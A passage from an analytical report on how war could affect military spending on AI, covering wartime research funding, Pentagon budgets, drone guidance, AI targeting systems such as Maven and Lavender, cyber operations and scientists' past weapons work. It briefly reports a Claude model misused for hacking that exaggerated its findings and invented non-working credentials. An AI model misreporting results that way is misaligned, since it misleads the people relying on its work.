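SAGE was also late. By the time it was complete, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, although the system stayed in service until 1984. Civilian computing benefited from SAGE much sooner than the military could make full use of it.

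### Does military research money attract private money?

The formula counts only government spending. The $30 billion figure would understate the effect on AI if military research also led companies to do more research of their own, and overstate it if military research took scientists and equipment away from civilian projects.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, looked for the long-run effect of OSRD's money in patent records. They collected all 2,254 of the agency's contracts from the archives and matched the resulting inventions to patents. Their unit of analysis was a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster they worked out an "OSRD rate", the percentage of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had paid for. Their main equation was, in simplified form:

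*ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error*

The coefficient β has a separate value for each year up to 1970, measured against 1930. The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes national booms and slumps. The β values therefore show whether clusters that received more wartime money grew faster than those that received less.

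The clusters did not differ in this way before 1940, which is the main reason to take the later difference seriously. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters jumped during the war, dropped when it ended and then rose steadily from the 1950s. A doubling of the OSRD rate was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. These percentages seem to be the paper's log coefficients without conversion. Converted exactly, a coefficient of 0.3 means about 23 per cent more patents for each doubling. In a separate comparison with clusters that had no OSRD patents, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year by 1970.

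In Middlesex County, OSRD paid for almost half of the communications patents of the 1940s. Patenting in that field grew nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

Patents without government funding rose by about as much as those with it, so government money alone does not explain the growth. The effect remained after Gross and Sampat accounted for OSRD's own contractors and for patents that built directly on OSRD inventions. They concluded that the wartime laboratories had attracted firms, researchers and public bodies to the same places, and that these then sustained one another.

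Bush and his colleagues may, however, have picked fields and places that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat answer that OSRD chose projects for their use in the war and paid little attention to later civilian demand. Trends before 1940 support this, though they cannot rule out that a field was about to grow for other reasons. A cluster can also grow by drawing firms away from other clusters, so the main results show a widening gap between places, not a net gain for the country. A comparison with Britain and France partly addresses this problem. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50 per cent more in the United States than in the other two countries.

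Patents are only indirect evidence about private spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) measures that spending directly, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. Simply comparing public and private research spending would be misleading, because governments may put money into industries that companies already find promising. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in public funding that has little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. For example, a government may spend more on military aircraft research because of a threat abroad, whatever the outlook for airlines.

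"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to spend roughly 5 per cent more of their own money on research. Productivity also rose. This is probably the best available evidence that military research does not only displace civilian research, at least in ordinary times and for changes of ordinary size.

### Applying those results when private money leads

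Applying the 10-to-5 ratio directly to AI gives an implausible result. Segal's figures are $3.3 billion of federal research money and $109 billion of private American investment. A 10 per cent rise in the federal amount would be $0.33 billion, and a 5 per cent rise in the private amount would be about $5.5 billion, so every public dollar would bring in more than sixteen private ones. The ratio comes from industries in which public and private research were much closer in size, so it is a poor guide to one in which the government is a minor funder.

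The size of the increase is another problem. Adding $30 billion to a federal base of $3.3 billion would multiply it by ten, and such a ratio could only be estimated from much smaller changes. Including existing defence research in the base would make the proportional increase smaller but still very large.

OSRD and SAGE had large effects partly because so few others were paying. OSRD's budget was ten to a hundred times what the federal government had previously invested in research. At the peak of the war, federal money supported nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war. SAGE supplied 80 per cent of IBM's computing revenue. To supply the same share of AI investment today, the government would have to spend $2.9 trillion a year alongside the four companies' $725 billion, which is more than the entire $2.7 trillion increase in the Korean pattern. Revenue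 and investment are different measures, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

Gross and Sampat doubt that their results would hold today, because the innovation system is larger, better developed and more global than it was in 1940. OSRD helped create technology clusters around Boston and elsewhere, but AI already has clusters, and a new military laboratory in San Francisco would have to compete for staff against companies that pay very well.

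The Second World War's effect on the direction of research may carry over better to AI. Radar made up 0.2 per cent of American patents between 1933 and 1940, but 6.6 per cent of patents from OSRD, the US wartime research agency. A few billion dollars a year could still help considerably with problems that AI companies have little commercial reason to solve, such as running a model on a vehicle that has lost its connection or training one on classified sensor data.

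The case for displacement is also stronger than Moretti and colleagues' data suggest. Even in the 1940s, OSRD was shorter of researchers than of money and had to rank its projects accordingly. AI is short of researchers, advanced chips and electricity. If a war cut the supply of chips, or the government took priority over other buyers, a new Pentagon data centre could mean one fewer civilian one. Total AI computing would then hardly rise, although the military would control more of it.

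For a war of two or three years, the estimate can mostly leave out long-run effects. The patent boom in Middlesex County, for example, began several years after OSRD closed.

### The Iran war and the accounts that pay for software

A war can even reduce military spending on AI for a time, as Lackey argued in July 2026. The Pentagon buys most of the AI software used in its commands from its operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel, training and repairs. Its separate fund for software is only a limited pilot. When operations cost more than planned, the Pentagon must fund both AI tools and flying hours from what is left.

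The Iran war cost more than planned. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told the House Appropriations Committee that the war had cost $29 billion, though the department admitted this figure was incomplete. The think tank CSIS later estimated the extra cost at $34 billion to $42 billion, and the Pentagon's figure had risen by November. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said his 2026 budget did not account for the war, and the Navy was already cutting exercises, flying hours and recruit training. Money normally runs short in September, the last month of the budget year, but in 2026 the shortage came months earlier.

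At the same time, the White House was ordering the armed forces to use more AI. An executive order on 2 June called for rapid adoption across the government, and a presidential memorandum three days later gave the same instruction to the national security agencies. On 24 June the administration asked Congress for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding. The Pentagon's $67.1 billion share included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs, but no dedicated line for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details of what it would buy.

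Lackey acknowledges that his employer, the software vendor Onebrief, would benefit from the funding he recommends. His account of how the Pentagon buys software is still plausible, and the budget figures do not depend on it. The missing budget line is weaker evidence than he suggests. As he concedes, supplementals rarely label money so narrowly, and a command whose operations account had been refilled could spend some of it on software. Even so, nothing in the request would have protected AI software from being cut first. If the entire "autonomy" item counted as AI, AI's share of the Pentagon's part would be 7.6 per cent, but the true figure could be close to zero.

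By contrast, the regular budget request for 2027 included $29.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls the "AI Arsenal", according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026), which relies on reporting by DefenseScoop. The money would pay for highly secure data centres, AI supercomputers and the graphics processors they use. The proposal also includes an investment fund for energy, manufacturing, communications and logistics. A Pentagon official described the initiative as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure".

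The request happens to be almost exactly the $30 billion used in the worked example. It equals 6.7 per cent of the $441 billion increase the administration wanted, more than three times SAGE's share. But it is weak evidence of the Iran war's effect, because the Pentagon had issued its AI strategy in January, before the first strikes, and an official linked the initiative to a White House plan from July 2025. It is better evidence of what a government would like to spend on AI during a peacetime buildup aimed mainly at China.

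Congress has so far enacted neither request. In early December the Pentagon was still running on stopgap funding, and the AI Arsenal had no new dedicated money. Nine months after the Iran war began, it had added no new full-year appropriations for military AI. A final spending bill may still include some of the data-centre money, and the Pentagon can still use funds from earlier years.

### Choosing a share

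The shares below are not fully comparable, because some describe money spent and others only money requested.

| Programme | Cost | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD, 1940–46 | $0.54bn | US cost of the Second World War | 0.2% |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2bn | US cost of the Second World War | 0.7% |
| SAGE, to 1963 | $8–10bn | rise in defence spending after 1950 | about 2% |
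| AI Arsenal, 2027 | $29.5bn, requested | requested rise in the defence budget | 6.7% |
| "Cybersecurity and autonomy", 2026 | $5.1bn, requested | Pentagon part of the supplemental | 7.6% at most |

A range of 1 to 7 per cent of the extra money seems reasonable for a major war, with 3 per cent as a working figure. The lower end allows for a war in which most of the money goes to ships, shells and pay, as it did in the Second World War. The upper end assumes that Congress would give the Pentagon roughly what it asked for in 2026 and that the money would not be diverted to the fighting. If the defence budget followed the post-2001 pattern and was $210 billion a year higher after three years, AI would receive between $2 billion and $15 billion a year. If it followed the Korean pattern, AI would receive between $27 billion and $190 billion a year. Only the upper part of the Korean range would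 be large compared with what technology companies already invest.

Assuming that AI would get a fixed share of the extra money may be wrong for a great-power war, however. The Manhattan Project's cost depended on the physics and the factories it needed, and its 0.7 per cent share of the war budget was not set in advance. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same fraction today would be about $130 billion a year, or 18 per cent of the four companies' planned investment. If the defence budget had only doubled, that would be 13 per cent of the increase, well above anything in the table.

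A government would spend on that scale only if it believed that AI could decide the war, and the money would still take time to arrive. OSRD's third-year budget was 23 times its first-year budget. For the first year of a war, an estimate of 1 per cent or less is probably safer, and the Iran war suggests that the share could be zero.

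## Judging whether armed forces would want frontier models or simpler AI

Much of the AI used in war consists of small programs, such as those that keep a drone's camera on a moving truck. An armed force could therefore spend billions on AI and buy almost nothing from the companies that build frontier models. Whether it would do so depends on the tasks the war creates.

### Four tests for a military task

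In most cases, the choice between a frontier model and simpler AI depends on whether the system must work without a network link, how fast it must answer, how much each unit costs, and what happens if it makes an error.

An enemy who jams the radio link to a weapon also cuts it off from any model in a data centre. Even when the link works, a distant model may be too slow. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so it would fly about 140 metres if a model took five seconds to interpret a picture.

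Unit cost matters most when every weapon needs its own AI. A single data-centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws hundreds of watts, while the drone that would have to carry it may cost $500. At a headquarters, thousands of users can share one model. The damage an error does depends partly on whether someone is likely to notice it in time, so a bad paragraph in a draft plan, which an officer can correct, is usually less dangerous than a wrong set of coordinates discovered after the missile has landed.

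| Task | Must work without a link? | Time to answer | Cost limit per unit | Effect of an error | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance | Yes, under jamming | Under a second | Very tight | A lost drone or a wrong victim | Small vision model |
| Target selection | Rarely | Minutes to hours | Loose | Wrongful deaths, possibly many | Vision models, with a frontier model to combine reports |
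| Intelligence analysis | Rarely | Minutes to days | Loose | A missed or false warning | Frontier model |
| Planning | Rarely, at headquarters | Hours to days | Loose | A bad plan, if nobody catches it | Frontier model plus simulations |
| Logistics | Sometimes | Hours | Loose | Late or misdirected supplies | Scheduling software plus a frontier model |
| Software writing | Rarely | Minutes to days | Loose | A fault that tests may catch | Frontier model |
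| Cyber operations | Sometimes | Seconds to months | Loose | Damage beyond the target | The best frontier model available |

Some of these rows cover several jobs. In target selection, a specialised vision model can search satellite images for missile launchers more cheaply than a frontier model can, but it cannot read an intercepted message and connect that message to a launcher. In logistics, older mathematical software is good at fitting cargo onto aircraft, while a language model is useful for reading emails that explain why cargo is late.

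Frontier models and simpler AI are also less separate than the table suggests. Engineers can use a frontier model to label training images or write code for the small model that runs on a drone. A war that used up millions of drones would therefore create some demand for frontier models, although probably only a small part of the drone budget would be spent on them.

### Ukraine and the drone that loses its signal

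In Ukraine, it matters a great deal whether an AI system can work without a network connection, because both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. The signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops towards the ground. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A small vision model on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the signal disappears.

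Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures seem to come from Ukrainian accounts rather than a controlled trial, so the true gain may be smaller. Bondar also found that Ukrainian developers preferred to train small models on small datasets. Such models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly when conditions at the front change.

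The software company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, or about $1,500 a kit. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so the kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Local firms make cheaper modules, but most drones in the war still had a human pilot for the whole flight. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic control cable, so they can't be jammed and don't need AI.

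Fitting all 4.5 million drones with guidance at $1,500 each would cost $6.75 billion a year. That is a large sum for a single military task, but very little of it would go to OpenAI or Google.

### Israel's target lists and its language model

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, created a different demand. The Israeli military already had years of surveillance data on a small territory and wanted to identify targets from it faster than its analysts could.

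Yuval Abraham (2024), writing for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described Lavender, a system that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. They also said the military knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said its systems are tools that help analysts cross-check information.

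Some accounts now state the 10 per cent figure as fact. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, for example, says that Lavender had a "10% false positive rate". A false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system flags, but Abraham's sources described the share of flagged people who were innocent. If they were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were innocent. In a population of more than two million, the same mistakes would give a false positive rate of only about 0.2 per cent.

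Scoring people from phone and location data does not require a frontier model, but reading their conversations is closer to what frontier models do well. Davies and Abraham reported in The Guardian in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was training its own language model on a vast store of intercepted Arabic calls and messages, with help from reservists who worked at technology firms. The unit had sped up the project after October 2023, and the model was still in training in the second half of 2024. Some former officials confirmed the project, but it remained unclear whether the unit had put the model into service.

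Meanwhile, the Israeli military bought commercial AI. The Associated Press reported in February 2025, partly from internal company data, that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was almost 200 times the level of the week before the attack. That ratio reflects the tiny starting point as much as the war. Still, a government with excellent engineers and unique data needed more than a year to train its own language model but could rent one within weeks.

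### What is on record about Iran

The Iran war is the first large campaign in which the United States has used frontier models. Officials have confirmed on the record that AI helped choose targets, but most of the detail about how it did so comes from anonymous sources and is harder to check.

DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a video that AI tools were helping to sift "vast amounts of data in seconds". He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither man said how long an officer spent on each target, so Cooper's assurance is hard to assess.

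*US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post article based on unnamed sources. Two of them said that Maven with Claude had produced hundreds of possible targets while the strikes were being planned, given exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The article says the system also assessed the damage afterwards. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, some reports say the military used AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that US forces had used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon had not said how, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Emil Michael told the network that the department used Claude to summarise documents and improve logistics, but he did not link either use to Iran, according to Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude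 AI in Iran Attacks* (2026).

The most formal statement so far then came in a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP has brought against xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres in Mississippi and Tennessee. In June the government came to the company's defence. According to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley stated under oath that Maven was using xAI's Grok and had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible.

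His statement leaves Grok's part in those strikes uncertain. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) points out that Stanley did not describe how operators had used the model. Press reports name Claude as the model in Maven during the same four days, though both models may have been running. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it wanted the court to keep xAI's power on. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that in October xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". The company's brief cites declarations already filed in the case, so it adds little independent evidence.

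The number of strikes doesn't measure what a frontier model contributed. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, years before it could use a model like Claude. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes Claude's contribution as letting far more people question the system in ordinary language. Older vision software may have found many of the 13,000 targets, and human analysts presumably found others.

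The best-documented uses of AI in the war are less dramatic. When the war began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, seated its data scientists beside the officers in its operations centre. They had to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours and built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One app picked out State Department cables that might affect the command's work, such as those reporting overflight restrictions. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, including late arrivals, in a report that used to take four or five people hours.

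Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, made these claims on the record, but he has reason to praise his own team and gave no error rates. The tools passed three of the four tests easily because they ran on a headquarters network, could take several seconds to respond and cost little per user. Their errors might be harder to notice than they seem, though, because people use the summaries to avoid reading hundreds of pages.

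### What the Pentagon is buying

The May 2026 agreements for classified networks are the clearest sign that the Pentagon wants frontier models for serious work. Not all of them are purchases. Some of the eight companies were already on contract when the Pentagon announced the deals, while others were still settling the details, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026). According to TechSpot, several companies said that no one would use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the announcement refers only to lawful operational use.

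Two of the suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, concentrate on open models, which a customer can inspect, alter and run on its own machines. Such a model could be attractive even if it were worse than the best closed one, because it could run in a shipping container full of chips near the front, where a link to a distant data centre might fail, and its developer could not switch it off. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, told the DefenseTalks conference in September that he wanted computing of this kind "at the edge", according to Harper. He also called secure computing one of the department's biggest problems, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

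The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil for everyday work in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. It was meant for more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, and about 40 per cent of them had tried it within five months, if the department's count of 1.3 million users is right. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the models are approved for sensitive but unclassified information, and that the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms.

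Users' accounts of the portal are mixed. One official told Vincent that he refused to look at his team's work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official who worked so much faster at home on a private Claude subscription complained that the portal could not reach his inbox and had no API to let other programs call the model, so users had to copy text in and out by hand. He also complained that he could not build agents, though this may not apply everywhere, since in July a GenAI.mil team was training sailors in Hawaii to build them. Both officials spoke anonymously, and two accounts are too few to represent 1.3 million users.

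Maven is a better guide to wartime demand. It had only just passed 20,000 users in mid-2025, according to Republic World. Mazol said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and he linked that growth to the war. But the number had already more than doubled in the half-year or so before the first strikes, so the war may have kept the growth going without speeding it up.

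Armed forces could also use frontier models heavily without spending much on them. Terrill reported that Stanley told the court in June that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. At an illustrative commercial price of $10 per million tokens, two billion would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. Secure computing costs much more, and agents that work for hours could multiply the number of tokens many times. But even if the bill rose a hundredfold, it would be about $730 million a year, a small part of the $30 billion a year in the earlier worked example. Most of a large AI budget would have to go on data centres, the software around the models, or weapons.

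The planned Autonomous Warfare Command suggests that the US military wants AI for weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version. Under the memo, officials must take their proposals for the command's powers to Congress by the end of December. A new combatant command needs a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one.

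The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. That goal favours very cheap AI in very large numbers. A frontier model might help the command's staff plan an attack by a thousand drones, but it would be too expensive to use on each drone.

A longer war would probably move demand back towards headquarters work. Stanley told the same conference that the Pentagon was already good at tactical uses of AI but poor at connecting its supply chains, from early suppliers through procurement to units in the field. He wanted to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days, and admitted that the department had underestimated how long past wars would last. Frontier models have an advantage in untidy, text-heavy work such as connecting thousands of suppliers' records.

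### Why cyber ability would matter most in a great-power war

The four tests give a different result for cyber operations than for everything else in the table. Most of the work happens in data centres. Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so a few seconds' delay hardly matters, and a successful break-in is worth far more than the computing it used. Above all, a slightly better model can be much more useful than the next best, because each side is looking for flaws that the other has missed, and the other side is probably using a frontier model too. A drone's guidance only has to be good enough to hit its target, so a more capable model would add little.

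Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that hackers had used its frontier model, Claude, against about thirty organisations by that September, and that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic believed the Chinese state backed the hackers. They still had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work. Models have improved since then, so the episode understates what a government could do now.

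In a limited war, the stronger side has alternatives to cyberattacks. The United States could bomb an Iranian command post instead of hacking it. But bombing the Chinese mainland would risk nuclear escalation. A cyberattack might disable a port or a radar network at less risk, although one that affected nuclear command systems could be just as dangerous. China can also strike back inside the United States. American agencies warned in February 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had infiltrated US communications, energy, transport and water networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Defenders would want the best model available to find such intruders and repair the flaws they use.

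Training models to refuse requests hinders both cyber attack and cyber defence, since defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A government in a great-power war would therefore probably press hardest for unrestricted models in cyber operations. It would also want them early, since an attacker has to get into a network before it needs to switch something off.

The war in Ukraine is a reason not to overestimate the effect. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on the morning of the invasion in February 2022, but their later attacks helped the Russian army much less than many experts had expected. Errors can also be expensive. NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. A commander might hesitate to let a model run such an operation unsupervised.

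### Does war shorten testing?

A war puts pressure on everyone to use new systems sooner. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials about ten projects out of more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI, including systems that identify targets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

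The staffing findings are perhaps more worrying. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts and that 29 of the 64 steps in its plan were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The GAO report is fairly weak evidence, however, that war shortens testing. The auditors selected the ten projects, so the answers may not hold for the other 290 or more. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring would work, and finding risks is part of the purpose of testing. A larger problem is that oversight was already thin before the Iran war. The council lapsed before the war, and the count of vacant posts dates from February, while the war began on the last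 day of that month. Hegseth had already said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth's reply deserves consideration, because people also die when useful tools are delayed. If a new tool would save 20 soldiers a month, three months of testing would mean 60 deaths it could have prevented. In Ukraine, each side keeps changing how it jams the other, so guidance software that spent six months in trials might be useless by the time it was deployed. The argument is strongest when an error would mostly waste a drone or delay a shipment.

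The case against delaying AI for testing is much weaker for target selection. At 340 targets a day, each percentage point of error means about 100 wrong targets a month, unless a person catches them. A test that removed even one point of error could save more lives than would be lost to the delay, although many of those saved would be civilians on the other side, whose lives a government at war may value less. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on the school at Minab. It remains unclear whether AI played any part in choosing that target.

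A quick test can give a commander a usable estimate of a system's error rate. Abraham's sources said that the Israeli military approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked several hundred of the names it produced and judged 90 per cent correct. A random sample of 300 would put the true figure between roughly 87 and 93 per cent, if the checkers were right. On this account, the military had a usable estimate of how often Lavender was wrong and approved it anyway. The war seems to have affected how many mistakes the military would accept more than how much it knew about them.

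In an earlier review of weapons testing in general, the GAO found that involving testers and users from the start and testing in repeated short rounds could speed up delivery, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon accepted seven of the thirteen recommendations in full and five in part. Transportation Command worked in much this way during the Iran war, with officers trying each tool beside the people who had built it, but a mistake that delays a cargo flight does far less harm than a mistake in an air strike.

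## Using earlier wars to judge whether scientists take military work

Armed forces can get the AI they want only if enough skilled people agree to build it. Governments have asked scientists to do military work in every large war since 1914, and most of those asked agreed. Those who refused usually objected to one weapon or one use of it, and many did other military work before or afterwards.

### Poison gas, 1914–18

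Fritz Haber, the German chemist who had worked out how to make ammonia from the air, volunteered for war work soon after the fighting began in 1914. He and 92 other scientists, artists and writers signed a manifesto defending Germany's conduct in Belgium. Albert Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert refused to sign, according to the Davidson Institute.

Haber's institute in Berlin turned chlorine into a weapon, and German troops released it at Ypres on 22 April 1915. By the end of the war, about 1,000 German scientists were working on gas, about 150 of them at his institute, and the institute's budget had grown fifty-fold. The army's special gas units attracted physicists and chemists who would otherwise have served in the trenches, including the future Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, James Franck and Gustav Hertz. The physicist Max Born turned down every offer to work on gas but developed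 radio equipment for military aircraft.

Haber thought Germany's cause was just and argued that gas would shorten the war. Patriotism explains only part of his zeal, because most German scientists were patriotic and few did as much. He also enjoyed the influence, and recalled in 1933 that he had been more powerful than a great army commander. He maintained that killing with gas was no worse than killing with guns, and the Linda Hall Library has some sympathy for that view. The British physicist Ernest Rutherford refused to shake his hand.

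Rutherford's disgust was a poor guide to what Allied scientists would do. Within a day of the gas attack at Ypres, the British commander in France asked London for similar weapons. Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) notes that the moral outrage was immediate but brief, and that the Allies were using their own gas within months. Germany's first use probably made it much easier for British and French chemists to take similar work.

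### Fear of a German bomb, 1939–45

Early in 1939, soon after German chemists reported splitting the uranium atom, the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and Europe to withhold results that might lead to a bomb. He feared that physicists in Germany would read them. Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy, thought a bomb unlikely but reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and the Americans saw little point in holding back after that.

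A second attempt to withhold fission research from publication worked better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journal editors sent papers on fission before printing them, and authors voluntarily agreed to delay any that might help an enemy. By then Germany had conquered much of Europe, and one committee could deal with all the main journals. However, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had disappeared, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

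Hans Bethe, a German refugee at Cornell University, began working on armour penetration without being asked after France fell in 1940, and later worked on radar. Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried, who both knew him, wrote in Physics Today (2005) that he resisted joining the atomic bomb project for months because he thought it could not produce a weapon in time. He changed his mind after seeing how close Fermi was to a chain reaction. A forecaster who took him for a conscientious objector in early 1942 would have misunderstood his reason and wrongly expected him to keep refusing.

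Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, he explained that he had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Late that year an American intelligence team found that Germany had no large bomb project. An article in The New York Review of Books reports that Rotblat later said this news made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

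OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department history, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. That count probably understates how many had doubts. Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving, so none of them could learn from his example.

Rotblat had heard why others stayed. Those with a troubled conscience most often said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. He was writing forty years later and had himself left, so his impression of the majority deserves some caution. But he was also hard on himself, and admitted that he might do the same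 again in a similar situation.

The best-organised dissent came from the Manhattan Project's laboratory at the University of Chicago. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) links this dissent to the scientists there having finished their main tasks. James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas units thirty years earlier, chaired a committee that completed its report on 11 June 1945. Its members warned that a surprise attack on Japan could make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a government committee had already decided on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

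On 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused published surrender terms (*Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, kept it from his staff, according to Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!*. The absence of signatures from Los Alamos therefore does not show that the scientists there approved of using the bombs.

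The same month, the laboratory's managers held a secret poll. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff.

| Choice on the ballot, shortened | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
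| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides of the later argument over Hiroshima can find support in these figures. About 61 per cent chose one of the two options that began with military use in Japan, while 85 per cent preferred something short of immediate full use. The winning option did not define a "military demonstration", which might have meant a bomb on a naval base or one over open water. More importantly for estimating the supply of scientists, the 150 gave their opinions on using a weapon they had already helped to make, but nobody asked them whether they would stop work.

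### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–51

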